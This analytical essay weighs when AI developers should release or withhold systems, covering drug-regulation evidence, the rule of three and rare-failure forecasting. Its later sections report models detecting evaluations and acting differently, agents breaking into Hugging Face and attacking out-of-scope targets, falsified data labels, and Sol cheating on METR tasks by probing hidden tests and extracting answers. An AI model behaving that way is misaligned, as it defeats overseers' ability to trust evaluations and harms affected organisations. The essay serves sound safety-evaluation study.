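The illustration above corresponds to $b = 1$ and $d = 41$, because Gans counts damage before subtracting the benefit. If $\delta$ is 0.9, the opportunity to learn from use raises the tolerable chance of a defect from 2.4 per cent to about 4.5 per cent. That is a large change, although it would not quite justify releasing a system with a 5 per cent chance of a defect.

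Gans also compared this kind of learning with "lab learning", in which researchers can find harm without any real-world use. The effect of learning on early adoption differs from case to case:

| Where people learn about harm | Adoption can be reversed | Adoption cannot be reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Only in real use | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly; pessimists may adopt faster |
| In the laboratory | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly; pessimists do not change |

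An optimist here is someone who would adopt the technology even if they expected to learn nothing more about it. Optimists should slow down whenever adoption is irreversible, no matter where the learning takes place. The table therefore supports caution about publishing weights, and supports faster release mainly for hosted systems whose harms depend on how people use them.

Gans's model probably overstates what a developer would learn from a full release, because it assumes one period of full use reveals any harm with certainty. It also assumes the chance of finding harm grows in proportion to use. If the first thousand users would expose most of the defects that a million would, a small trial is much better than a full release or a long delay. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause, while it is still possible to limit the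 damage.

### What people lose by waiting

During a delay, users lose whatever the system would have done for them. Gans cites several studies in which AI tools raised productivity, especially for workers with less skill or experience. For an ordinary office product, most of this benefit remains after a delay of a few months, so $B'$ is close to $B$. But the loss adds up if the developer delays every new model.

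The developer also loses revenue, though only part of this is a loss to society. If its customers buy a similar product from a rival, the developer loses the whole sale while the customers lose only the difference in quality. A developer that counts all its lost revenue in $B$ will therefore overstate how much everyone else loses by waiting. The rival's product may also be less safe.

The prospect of stricter rules can also discourage investment. Gans cites research by Galasso and Luo on medical implants, where patenting fell by 35 per cent after a potential extension of product liability law. AI companies may not react as strongly, but a withholding rule could prevent some systems from being built.

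Withholding a model also delays what can be learned only from real use. Researchers can find a model's direct effects in a laboratory, but they have trouble predicting how people will adapt to them. Gans gives the example of generative AI in schools, which could make assessment harder and demotivate students at first, but provide new and personalised ways of learning in the longer term. Early tests can also miss harms. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short study and then change people's behaviour once millions of them use it.

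Better evidence costs money too. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, August 2026) reported that OpenAI's new monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing it needed. The monitoring runs classifiers on a model's internal activity at every token (a small unit of text) and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity. OpenAI required it for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as its Sol model, and for all use of its Astra model with tools.

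Suppose such monitoring reduced the delayed benefit in the illustration by a fifth, so that $B'$ fell from 0.9 to 0.72, but raised detection power from 0.5 to 0.9. The value of releasing after a clean result would rise from −0.23 to +0.42, so the monitoring would be well worth the lost benefit. This comparison is rough, because using a fifth of the computing for monitoring need not reduce the benefit by a fifth, and the gain depends on how much misbehaviour the classifiers catch.

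Skipping the monitoring can also lead to large losses. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not running it on the model that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what that model could do. Its estimate of $q$ was therefore too low, and it had used that estimate to decide how much evidence to gather.

### What drug approval shows

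Drug regulation offers some of the best evidence on the harm caused by withholding. In 1962, the United States began requiring proof that a new drug was effective as well as safe, and removed the 180-day limit on the FDA's decision. *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) estimated what patients lost as a result.

He first built a statistical model of how many new chemical entities, meaning drugs with a single active formula never sold before, reached the market each year between 1948 and 1962. The model used the size of the drug market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. It predicted about 41 a year after 1962, but only about 16 a year appeared. The United States also fell behind Britain, introducing 1.13 times as many new drugs in 1960 and 1961 but only 0.52 times as many from 1966 to 1971.

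Peltzman then used prices and market shares to estimate how much more the missing drugs would have been worth to patients than they would have cost. He put the loss at 300 to 400 million dollars a year. Patients also wasted less money on ineffective drugs, but he thought this saving was much smaller. Overall, he estimated that the law affected patients like a 5 to 10 per cent tax on their drug purchases.

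The most relevant finding for AI is that the FDA's new test seemed to stop good drugs about as often as bad ones. Peltzman thought that an arbitrary quota on new drugs would have produced much the same results. In the decision model, $s$ equals $f$ for such a test, so a clean result carries no information and the test only adds delay and refusals. Some of his own data were more favorable to the law. He counted the drugs that the American Medical Association judged ineffective, doubtful or no better than a cheaper alternative. These made up 16 of the 80 evaluated drugs from 1960 to 1962, but only 9 of the 94 from 1964 to 1970.

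His estimate is uncertain, partly because the model of drug introductions rested on only 15 annual observations. The new law also came just after the scandal over thalidomide, a drug that caused birth defects in Europe, and the scandal alone may have made companies and doctors more cautious. The British comparison partly controls for this, because companies there had the same reason for caution.

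A more serious problem for this question is that Peltzman left drug safety out of the article and acknowledged that his analysis was inadequate for unusually harmful or unusually beneficial drugs. He said a separate study of these drugs made the law look worse. But the article mostly measures what patients lose when useful drugs don't arrive and what they save on useless ones, and an AI system with a severe defect is more like a harmful drug such as thalidomide than a useless one.

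Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, compared the harm of approving a drug that doesn't work with the harm of refusing one that does. Standard clinical trials allow a 2.5 per cent chance of approving an ineffective drug. The researchers calculated which rate would do the least harm for each of 25 deadly diseases. They used American data on death and disability to score the severity of each disease from 0 to 1, given the treatments available. Pancreatic cancer scored 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05, while the adverse effects of medical treatment scored 0.07. The harm of refusing an effective drug depended on the disease's score, and the harm of approving an ineffective one depended on the score for adverse effects. They also counted the delay from a larger trial as a harm, and assumed before each trial that the drug had an even chance of working.

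The estimated best rate of false approval was 27.9 per cent for pancreatic cancer drugs and 1.2 per cent for prostate cancer drugs. The journal version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gave ranges of 23.9 to 27.8 per cent and 1.2 to 1.5 per cent. The standard rate was therefore far too strict for pancreatic cancer drugs and slightly too lax for prostate cancer drugs. A single cut-off for all AI systems would probably also be too strict for some and too lax for others.

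The method applies to AI better than the numbers do. On those scores, a false approval is about a tenth as bad as a false refusal for pancreatic cancer, and 1.4 times as bad for prostate cancer. In the illustration above, it is 40 times as bad. The reasoning that justifies leniency towards a drug for dying patients would therefore justify much stricter rules for an AI system like the one in the illustration.

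### Who pays for each mistake

When a patient with pancreatic cancer tries a new drug, the person who may benefit is also the one who may be harmed. An AI release often benefits some people and harms others. The developer collects revenue and its customers get a useful tool, while much of the damage may fall on people who are neither.

Acemoglu and Lensman show that companies adopt a risky technology too early because they take account of only some of the damage. Suppose the developer in the illustration would receive the whole benefit of 1 but bear only a quarter of the loss of 40. Releasing the untested system would then be worth +0.45 to the developer and −1.05 to society as a whole. Companies might also adopt the technology for the wrong uses, since the most profitable uses can be among the most harmful. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of disinformation on social media, which could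 be disastrous for democracy and profitable for the platforms.

The model's assumption that companies keep all the output they produce favours this conclusion. A real developer captures only part of the benefit, because customers buy a product only if it is worth more to them than its price. If the developer received 0.3 of the benefit in the same example, releasing would be worth about −0.22 to it, so it would withhold the system out of self-interest. Companies may therefore be too cautious with products that mostly benefit others, such as a tool for poor hospitals. They are more likely to be reckless when the product is lucrative and the victims are hard to identify.

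Regulators face different incentives because false approvals are usually more visible than false refusals. The FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market under the old law, apart from experimental use. Yet Peltzman doubted that Congress would have passed the 1962 amendments without the scandal. Birth defects in Europe created pressure for a law whose main new requirement was proof of effectiveness. Nobody could name the 25 or so additional drugs per year that his model predicted without the amendments, so no patient could complain of missing a particular one.

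Peltzman also found a hint of this effect in hospitals. New drugs introduced before 1962 had about 6 per cent of hospital sales in their categories after one year, compared with 14 per cent elsewhere. After four years, their hospital share was about 12 per cent, close to their share outside hospitals. He suggested that large institutions might avoid new drugs because one wrong decision would affect many patients and attract publicity, though he acknowledged that their committees might just be slow.

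An AI developer may be biased toward releasing too soon. It sees lost sales immediately, and investors notice a missed launch, but nobody may ever trace a fraud or a leak back to its model. The usual complaint that regulators are overcautious is therefore little reason to expect the same of a company deciding alone.

### When delay is permanent

Some benefits disappear permanently if a release comes too late. A model that could detect an epidemic early is of little use once the disease has spread, and a patient who dies during a long evaluation gets nothing from the eventual release.

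Suppose again that the chance of a defect is 1 per cent and $L$ is 40, but that testing would reduce the benefit of a sound release from 1 to 0.1. Even with the stronger test, releasing after a clean result is worth only +0.05, compared with +0.59 for releasing at once. If the chance of a defect is 5 per cent, however, withholding is still better than both, because the shrinking benefit makes testing less worthwhile without making an untested release safer.

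The result changes if the benefit is as large as the possible loss. Suppose both are 40, the chance of a defect is 5 per cent, and testing would again reduce the benefit by a tenth. Releasing at once is worth +36, while releasing after the stronger test is worth about +31, because of the delay and because the test rejects some sound systems by mistake. A developer could reasonably skip the test. But developers would also have a motive to describe an ordinary product this way, so someone other than the developer should check whether the benefit is that large and whether delay would destroy it.

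Even in an emergency, the developer can often release the system to a limited group. It might give an untested epidemic model to a few public health agencies, which would compare its warnings with their own data before acting. If this kept 40 per cent of the benefit in the original illustration but only 5 per cent of the possible loss, the limited release would be worth +0.28. A full release would be worth −1.05, and withholding the model would be worth zero.

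## How much can testing prove about rare failures?

All these calculations took the test's detection power as given. When a system fails rarely, detection power depends mostly on the number of trials, and developers often cannot run enough of them. This would be a problem even if every model behaved the same in tests as in use, and some do not.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ on each use, and that one use has no bearing on the next. The chance that $n$ trials all go well is $(1-p)^n$. A clean run would be very unlikely if $p$ were large, so it is evidence that $p$ is small. To find out how small, set the chance of a clean run at 5 per cent:

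$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After $n$ trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is $3/n$, a result statisticians call the rule of three. A system with any higher rate would have failed at least once in more than 95 per cent of tests of that length.

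Suppose a developer runs 10,000 trials without a failure and releases the system, and people then use it 100 million times a day. The upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000, so the clean result is compatible with anywhere from zero to 30,000 failures a day. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the developer would need 300 million clean trials, equal to three days of use after release.

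The detection power of the same test is $1-(1-p)^n$, and it falls quickly as failures become rarer:

| True failure rate | Chance that 10,000 trials expose it | Failures a day in 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1% | 100 |

In the earlier illustration, where a defect did 40 times as much harm as a sound release did good, the developer needed a detection power of about 62 per cent. Ten thousand trials are just enough to reach that for a failure that happens once in 10,000 uses, but they fall short for anything rarer. Whether that shortfall matters depends on how harmful the failure is, since a hundred emptied bank accounts a day would be far worse than a hundred clumsy translations.

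Medical journals first discussed the rule in 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. In their guidance, regulators now tell drug companies to use it to estimate the frequency of side effects that were discovered only after a drug went on sale. The resulting estimate can overstate the danger, since the true rate may be far below the upper bound.

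The bound can also be too low if graders miss failures. When a trial reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how many patients took part, for how long, and how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. If graders notice only half of an AI system's failures, the bound doubles to $6/n$, and 10,000 trials with no observed failures are compatible with 60,000 failures a day.

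### Driverless cars

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation study, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. Road accidents in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars have no higher a death rate, a developer would have to run them for 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

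A test with no deaths is the most favourable case, because even a very safe fleet will eventually kill someone. If driverless cars were 20 per cent safer than human drivers, a developer would need about 5 billion miles of driving for an even chance of demonstrating it. An 80 per cent chance would take about 11 billion miles, or roughly 500 years for the same fleet. Demonstrating an improvement of only 5 per cent would take 215 billion miles.

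More common harms are much easier to measure. Americans reported 77 road injuries per 100 million miles, and the fleet could show that its injury rate is no higher by driving 3.9 million miles without an injury, which would take about two months. Developers could therefore find out fairly soon whether their cars injure people more often than human drivers do, while still not knowing whether they kill people more often.

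The industry has since driven much further. According to the IIHS, an American road safety institute, Waymo reported 20.9 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix in 2024, 13.5 million in San Francisco and 5.03 million in Los Angeles. At that pace, 275 million miles would take about seven years. Waymo drove those miles on public roads, so other road users bore some of the risk while it gathered the evidence. Kalra and Paddock had thought it might be impossible to establish the cars' safety before the public used them, and suggested pilot studies as an intermediate step.

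### Software that almost never fails

Aviation regulators have set much stricter targets, such as less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that barely met this target would still have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years, according to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993).

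In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to verify a target of this kind. A system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight fails on average once in 10 billion hours. Engineers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies.

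Some engineers hoped to save time by extrapolating from the progress of debugging. In an earlier experiment, the chance that one program would fail on a given input fell from 98 per cent after the first fix to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but testers would need about 340,000 years to find the 23rd bug.

Another idea was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote, so the system fails only when two of them fail together. If three versions each failed independently once in a million runs, at least two would fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But Knight and Leveson tested 27 separately written versions on a million inputs and found that versions failed together far more often than they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain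 that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that causes one version to fail is more likely to cause another to fail.

Engineers cannot easily confirm independence by testing either. Butler and Finelli imagined two versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If these were independent, they would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they instead failed together once in 10 million hours, a test lasting 100 years would probably still show no coincident failure. An AI developer also assumes independence if it concludes that a filter and a monitor that each miss one attack in a thousand will together miss only one in a million.

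Littlewood and Strigini approached the problem by asking what someone with no prior opinion should believe after watching a program run for $t_0$ hours without a failure. They put the chance that it will last another $t$ hours at

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a system has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one, but only about a one in a thousand chance of running another million. Someone who wants even odds of a billion more failure-free hours must first observe a billion. The international safety standard IEC 61508 contains a similar warning about using statistical tests to demonstrate very high reliability, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

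Other grounds for confidence, such as a developer's record with earlier products, help less than one might expect. If all $n$ of its previous systems turned out well, similar reasoning gives a probability of $(n+1)/(n+2)$ that the next one will too. After ten successes, the eleventh system therefore still has a one in twelve chance of falling short. Even this estimate assumes that the new system resembles the old ones, which is doubtful for a new generation of AI model.

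None of this rules out highly reliable software. Bell's telephone switches reportedly met a target of at most three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But the evidence for that record came from running a great many switches in real use.

Littlewood and Strigini also discussed designing the software's surroundings so that safety does not depend on such high reliability. Under guidelines for the British nuclear industry, engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so they also needed separate safety mechanisms. About 30,000 trials without a failure can support a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands. By contrast, Buhl and colleagues' example objective for an AI safety case is a chance of catastrophe below one in ten million per year, which would take 30 million years of operation without a catastrophe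 to support.

Unlike aircraft makers, AI developers can run thousands of copies of a model at once. For short questions, 300 million trials would take about as much computing as three days of normal service. But someone has to judge the answers, and Butler and Finelli observed that checking an output often takes much longer than producing it. A developer could have another model judge them, but any failures that model missed would raise the bound on the failure rate, as they would with a human grader.

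### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

A prompt that produces a refusal on the first attempt may produce a dangerous answer on the thousandth, so counting failures discards information. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used this fact in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to predict failures that had not yet appeared in their tests.

For each query, the researchers measured the elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's response shows the unwanted behaviour. They could estimate it by sampling many responses to the same query or, with less computation, by calculating the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful response. Even if every sampled response is a refusal, the second method can show which queries came closer to eliciting the behaviour.

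In a large deployment, most of the danger often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a million queries will probably include some that are riskier than any in a test of a thousand. To predict how much riskier, Jones and colleagues used extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. They converted each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises as $p$ rises. If the highest scores follow a common pattern called the Gumbel distribution, the share of queries above a given score obeys

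$$\ln(\text{share of queries above } \psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

This is a straight line. Jones and colleagues fitted $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test and extended the line to rarer queries. Their forecast for the worst of $n$ queries is the point where the share equals $1/n$.

A simplified example uses two invented points instead of ten. Suppose that 1 in 100 test queries has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-6}$, and 1 in 1,000 has a probability of at least $10^{-4}$. The second group is ten times rarer, and the size of its exponent is a third smaller, 4 instead of 6. If the trend follows a straight line, each further factor of ten reduces the exponent by another third, to about 2.7 for the worst of 10,000 queries and 1.8 for the worst of 100,000. That last query would elicit the behaviour about 1.7 per cent of the time, although a test that sampled one response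 to each of 1,000 queries would almost certainly have found nothing.

Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how likely the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 was to elicit the instructions. Overall, 72 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability, rising to 86 per cent when they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000. That is impressive, but a factor of ten is a wide margin for a decision about release, since a forecast of 1 per cent could mean a true probability anywhere from 0.1 to 10 per cent.

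About 34 per cent of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error. A simpler method, which assumed the scores were normally distributed, gave forecasts that were too low 72 per cent of the time.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful response, although a model could word the same instructions in many ways. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. They correctly forecast whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time in 75 per cent of cases. They also found that the total risk could be high even when each query's risk was low. For example, if 100,000 queries each have a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, there is a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one.

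The method assumes that test queries come from the same population as real ones and that users do not adapt their queries to the model. The researchers report that their simulated deployments were at most about 1,000 times larger than their tests. Going from 10,000 trials to 100 million uses, the first day's total, would mean extending the line by a factor of 10,000. They expect the line to hold at larger scales, but checking this would have been too expensive. Evaluators must also know which behaviour to look for. Within those limits, a test with no failures yields much more information with this method than with the rule of three. A developer could also keep applying the method after release to estimate how much longer the deployment can continue at low risk.

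### When trials are not independent

The rule of three applies to independent trials, and 10,000 prompts may provide far fewer than 10,000 of them. Suppose a developer writes 100 scenarios and generates 100 variations of each. If the scenario largely determines whether the system fails, the number of independent trials is closer to 100 than 10,000, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 per cent instead of 0.03 per cent. Failures in real use can also cluster. If the bookkeeping agent cannot handle a new invoice format, every copy will start failing on the day a large supplier adopts it.

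Random trials that find no failures are weak evidence about deliberate misuse, because attackers do not choose their prompts at random. Suppose that one prompt in a billion gets past a model's safeguards. With 100 million random uses a day, such a prompt would turn up about once every ten days, and a developer's own random tests would almost never find it. But an attacker who searches systematically might find one within a week and publish it, and thousands of people could use it the same day. The developer therefore also needs red-teamers who search as hard as attackers would.

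Developers may be able to run only a few trials of long tasks. If an agent works through the night and its developer can build and check only 30 such tasks, a perfect result still leaves an upper bound of about 10 per cent on the failure rate. The thousand steps in each task can't be counted as 30,000 separate trials, because a mistake at one step can affect every later one. Small risks also add up over a long task. A one in 100,000 chance of a serious error at each step becomes about a 1 per cent chance over 1,000 steps.

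Test results also go out of date. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it could make the program. They saw no way to regain confidence except another long run without a failure. In a later message, which Derek M. Jones (2025) quoted on a mailing list, Strigini defended the RAND researchers' conclusion and noted that their calculation assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. AI developers often retrain a model or reword its instructions, and after each change it is hard to say how much of the old evidence still applies.

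### What undecidability theorems rule out

Some researchers argue that nobody could verify the safety of an arbitrary AI system, however many tests they ran. They rely on a theorem Henry Rice proved in 1953 about properties of what a program computes, rather than how it is written. Rice showed that if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

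*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the standard proof. A version about safety, which *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) credits to Alfonseca and colleagues, is easier to follow. For any program and any input, we can build a second program that runs the first on that input and does something harmful if the first finishes. The second program is harmful exactly when the first finishes, so a perfect safety checker could tell whether any program will ever finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

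*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies Rice's theorem to the question of whether a model's outputs meet a given standard of alignment. It concludes that developers should build alignment into a system's architecture rather than impose it on an arbitrary model afterwards, and that the architecture should guarantee that the model stops.

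The theorem rules out a checker that works for every possible program, but *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) notes that it may still be possible to settle a particular case. Anyone can verify, for example, that a program which prints "hello" and stops is harmless. A developer needs an answer only for its own model and can choose a design that makes the answer easier to find.

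The proof also depends on programs that might run forever. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* states that some restricted architectures with fixed-length inputs can be evaluated exactly, because a developer could in principle try every input. In practice, a model that reads 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about $10^{4699}$ possible inputs. The obstacle for such a model is the number of cases, as it was for aircraft software, rather than a logical impossibility. An agent that can write and run programs of any length is closer to the situation Rice described.

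The theorem also doesn't apply to statistical claims about a defined set of tasks. About 3,000 independent trials without a wrong payment would support the claim that the bookkeeping agent pays a wrong invoice less than once in 1,000 tasks.

A checker also does not have to decide every case, because it could approve only the systems it can prove safe and refuse all the others. It would never approve a dangerous system, but it would refuse some safe ones. A developer that withholds whatever it cannot evaluate has already accepted that drawback.

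Developers can sometimes prove something about the software around a model even if they can prove little about the model itself. If the company's payment software rejects any transfer above £500 without a clerk's signature, a programmer may be able to verify that short check completely, without predicting what the agent will try to do. But Littlewood and Strigini warned that a proof applies to a formal description of a system and its surroundings, and that description may not match reality. The £500 limit would not protect the company if the agent could split a large payment into smaller ones or persuade the clerk to sign.

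## Why might test results not describe the deployed system?

The rule of three assumes that a system fails as often in tests as in use. Suppose a model recognises 90 per cent of tests, never misbehaves in those, and behaves in the rest as it would with customers. Then only a tenth of the trials provide evidence about its behaviour in use. After 10,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate in use is 0.3 per cent instead of 0.03 per cent, which means up to 300,000 failures a day at 100 million uses a day. If the model recognised every test, even a billion trials without a failure would provide no evidence about how it behaves with customers.

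Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for its model Claude Opus 4.6 calls this possibility "the biggest challenge" in assessing alignment, which is whether a model's aims and behavior match its developer's intentions. Repeating a test also doesn't help if the test is too easy, faulty or poor at drawing out the model's abilities.

### Can models tell when they are being tested?

The most direct way to find out whether a model can tell tests from real use is to show it a transcript and ask which one it came from. Needham, Edkins and colleagues did this in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), and *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. Needham's team gave nine frontier models 1,000 transcripts collected from 61 sources. They scored each model by the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like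 than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The highest scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

Li and colleagues, who include researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), found two biases in this method. Needham's team had picked five questions that worked well on GPT-4.1, but a fixed set of questions can lower another model's score by up to 0.08. The scores also depended on which model had written the transcript. Every model Li's team tried as a judge rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. Which model wrote the conversation accounted for 11.25 per cent of the variation in the ratings of real conversations, when it should have accounted for none.

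Their own benchmark has 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones, and uses the questions that work best on each model. The 12 models they tested scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring highest. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that larger models are better at detecting tests, so the problem will probably grow.

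Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper bound, because a model that can't spot a test when asked to look for one is unlikely to spot it unprompted. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which they say nobody has tested. A high score also doesn't show that the model checks for tests while it works, or that it would act differently if it did.

Researchers can also look for remarks about testing in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Li and colleagues say that Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, found such remarks in up to a third of its runs with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They also cite Anthropic's report that the rate rose from 20 to 80 per cent over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo found such remarks in 41.1 per cent of samples from Astra, the most capable model OpenAI had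 broadly released by September 2026. The rate for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort was 27.7 per cent. At maximum effort, Astra's rate was 50.6 per cent.

These rates are lower bounds, since a model can recognise a test without saying so in writing. Models that don't reason in writing mention tests less than 1 per cent of the time, but it isn't obvious from their behaviour that they are unaware of being tested. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Mythos 5 had significant rates of evaluation awareness, which it did not always put into words.

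Even when a model doesn't mention that it is being tested, its awareness may be detectable in its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. According to Li and colleagues, Nguyen and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations of the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B and used it to detect whether the model was processing a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all the models in its sample distinguish tests from deployment at some layers of the network.

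A model might represent the difference between tests and real use without acting on it. Researchers can check by suppressing the representation and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6, according to a passage from its system card (the safety report published with a model) quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. The model became modestly more likely to go along with misuse and with harmful instructions from whoever had set it up, while results on other tests changed little. It may therefore help with misuse more readily in real use than ordinary tests suggest. Or the representation may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would respond to a real criminal as it does in tests. thezvi thought it should be fairly easy to find out which.

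### Two explanations for good behaviour

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while working on very hard hacking exercises. OpenAI then built a test around similar exercises and planted an easier target outside the part of the system the model was allowed to attack. At maximum reasoning effort, its older model GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55.4 per cent of runs, while Astra never attacked it.

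Astra may have learned to stay within its limits, or it may have suspected a test. OpenAI found that both models reasoned a lot about the exercise itself, and that Astra mostly considered whether the task was designed to be impossible. According to the news site Transformer, Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, suspected a different explanation: that OpenAI was "papering over specific problems" without fixing the drives behind them. OpenAI says it did not build training exercises to target this test, although it penalises cheating and unauthorised actions throughout training.

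In one of Apollo's simulations, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction, because Astra so often noticed that it was being tested and Apollo had only three days for the evaluation. Apollo's earlier work on Claude Opus 4.6 had also been inconclusive.

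A clean test result is weaker evidence if a defective agent can recognise the tests and behave well during them. In the bookkeeping example, the initial chance of a serious defect was 20 per cent, and a clean result from a suite with a 90 per cent chance of detecting one lowered that to about 2.4 per cent. If a defective agent had an even chance of recognising the suite and behaving well throughout, the suite's chance of detecting the defect would fall to 45 per cent, and the same clean result would leave a 12 per cent chance of a defect.

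Bad results can be ambiguous too. AISI placed Astra in simulated hacking challenges where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise, for example by trying to get malicious code accepted into other people's software. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, and was sometimes right about the flaws it noticed. If Astra attacks only when it correctly judges that the environment is simulated, the result is much weaker evidence of what it would do to a real company. But AISI notes that in earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly stated that parts of a real environment were simulated and then acted outside their permitted limits.

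The independent evaluator METR (2026) found that Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly. This somewhat reassured METR, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR said it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, since they might have learned to avoid detection. I think METR is right, so a developer cannot use a clean record alone to show that a model has improved.

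A model may suspect a test without saying so, which makes this harder to resolve. When a model writes that it suspects a test, the developer can set that trial aside. OpenAI compared Sol and Astra on simulated coding work and removed the tasks in which either model voiced suspicion. Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags for misbehaviour than Sol, but any tasks in which Astra suspected a test without saying so remained in the comparison. Suppressing awareness inside the model may not remove it either. According to thezvi, Anthropic found that doing this reduced what Claude Opus 4.6 said about being tested but had little effect on its unspoken awareness.

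### When the test runs out of range

METR's best-known measure of ability is the time horizon. METR first estimates how long human experts take to complete each task in a set, mostly software tasks. It then runs a model on the tasks, fits a curve relating success to task length, and finds the length at which the model would succeed half the time.

A set of tasks can measure the limit of a model's ability only if it includes tasks that the model usually fails. In May 2026, METR added a notice to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR had explained that March that the suite has only about 230 tasks and none over 30 hours. The human times for the long tasks are also mostly estimates. METR reported in January that it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

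METR normally runs each task six times. Running each 60 times would give a more precise success rate on the same tasks, but it would not show how the model does on a task that takes a month. METR's estimate would still depend on how it fits a curve to the results. For recent models, METR calculated that other reasonable curves would lower the estimate by up to 35 per cent.

Sol's results had an additional problem. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with its usual software. For example, Sol exploited its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests, and once extracted source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

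| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure understates Sol's ability if it could have solved the task honestly. Counting the attempt as a success overstates it, because finding the answer is different from doing the work. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest figure would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks.

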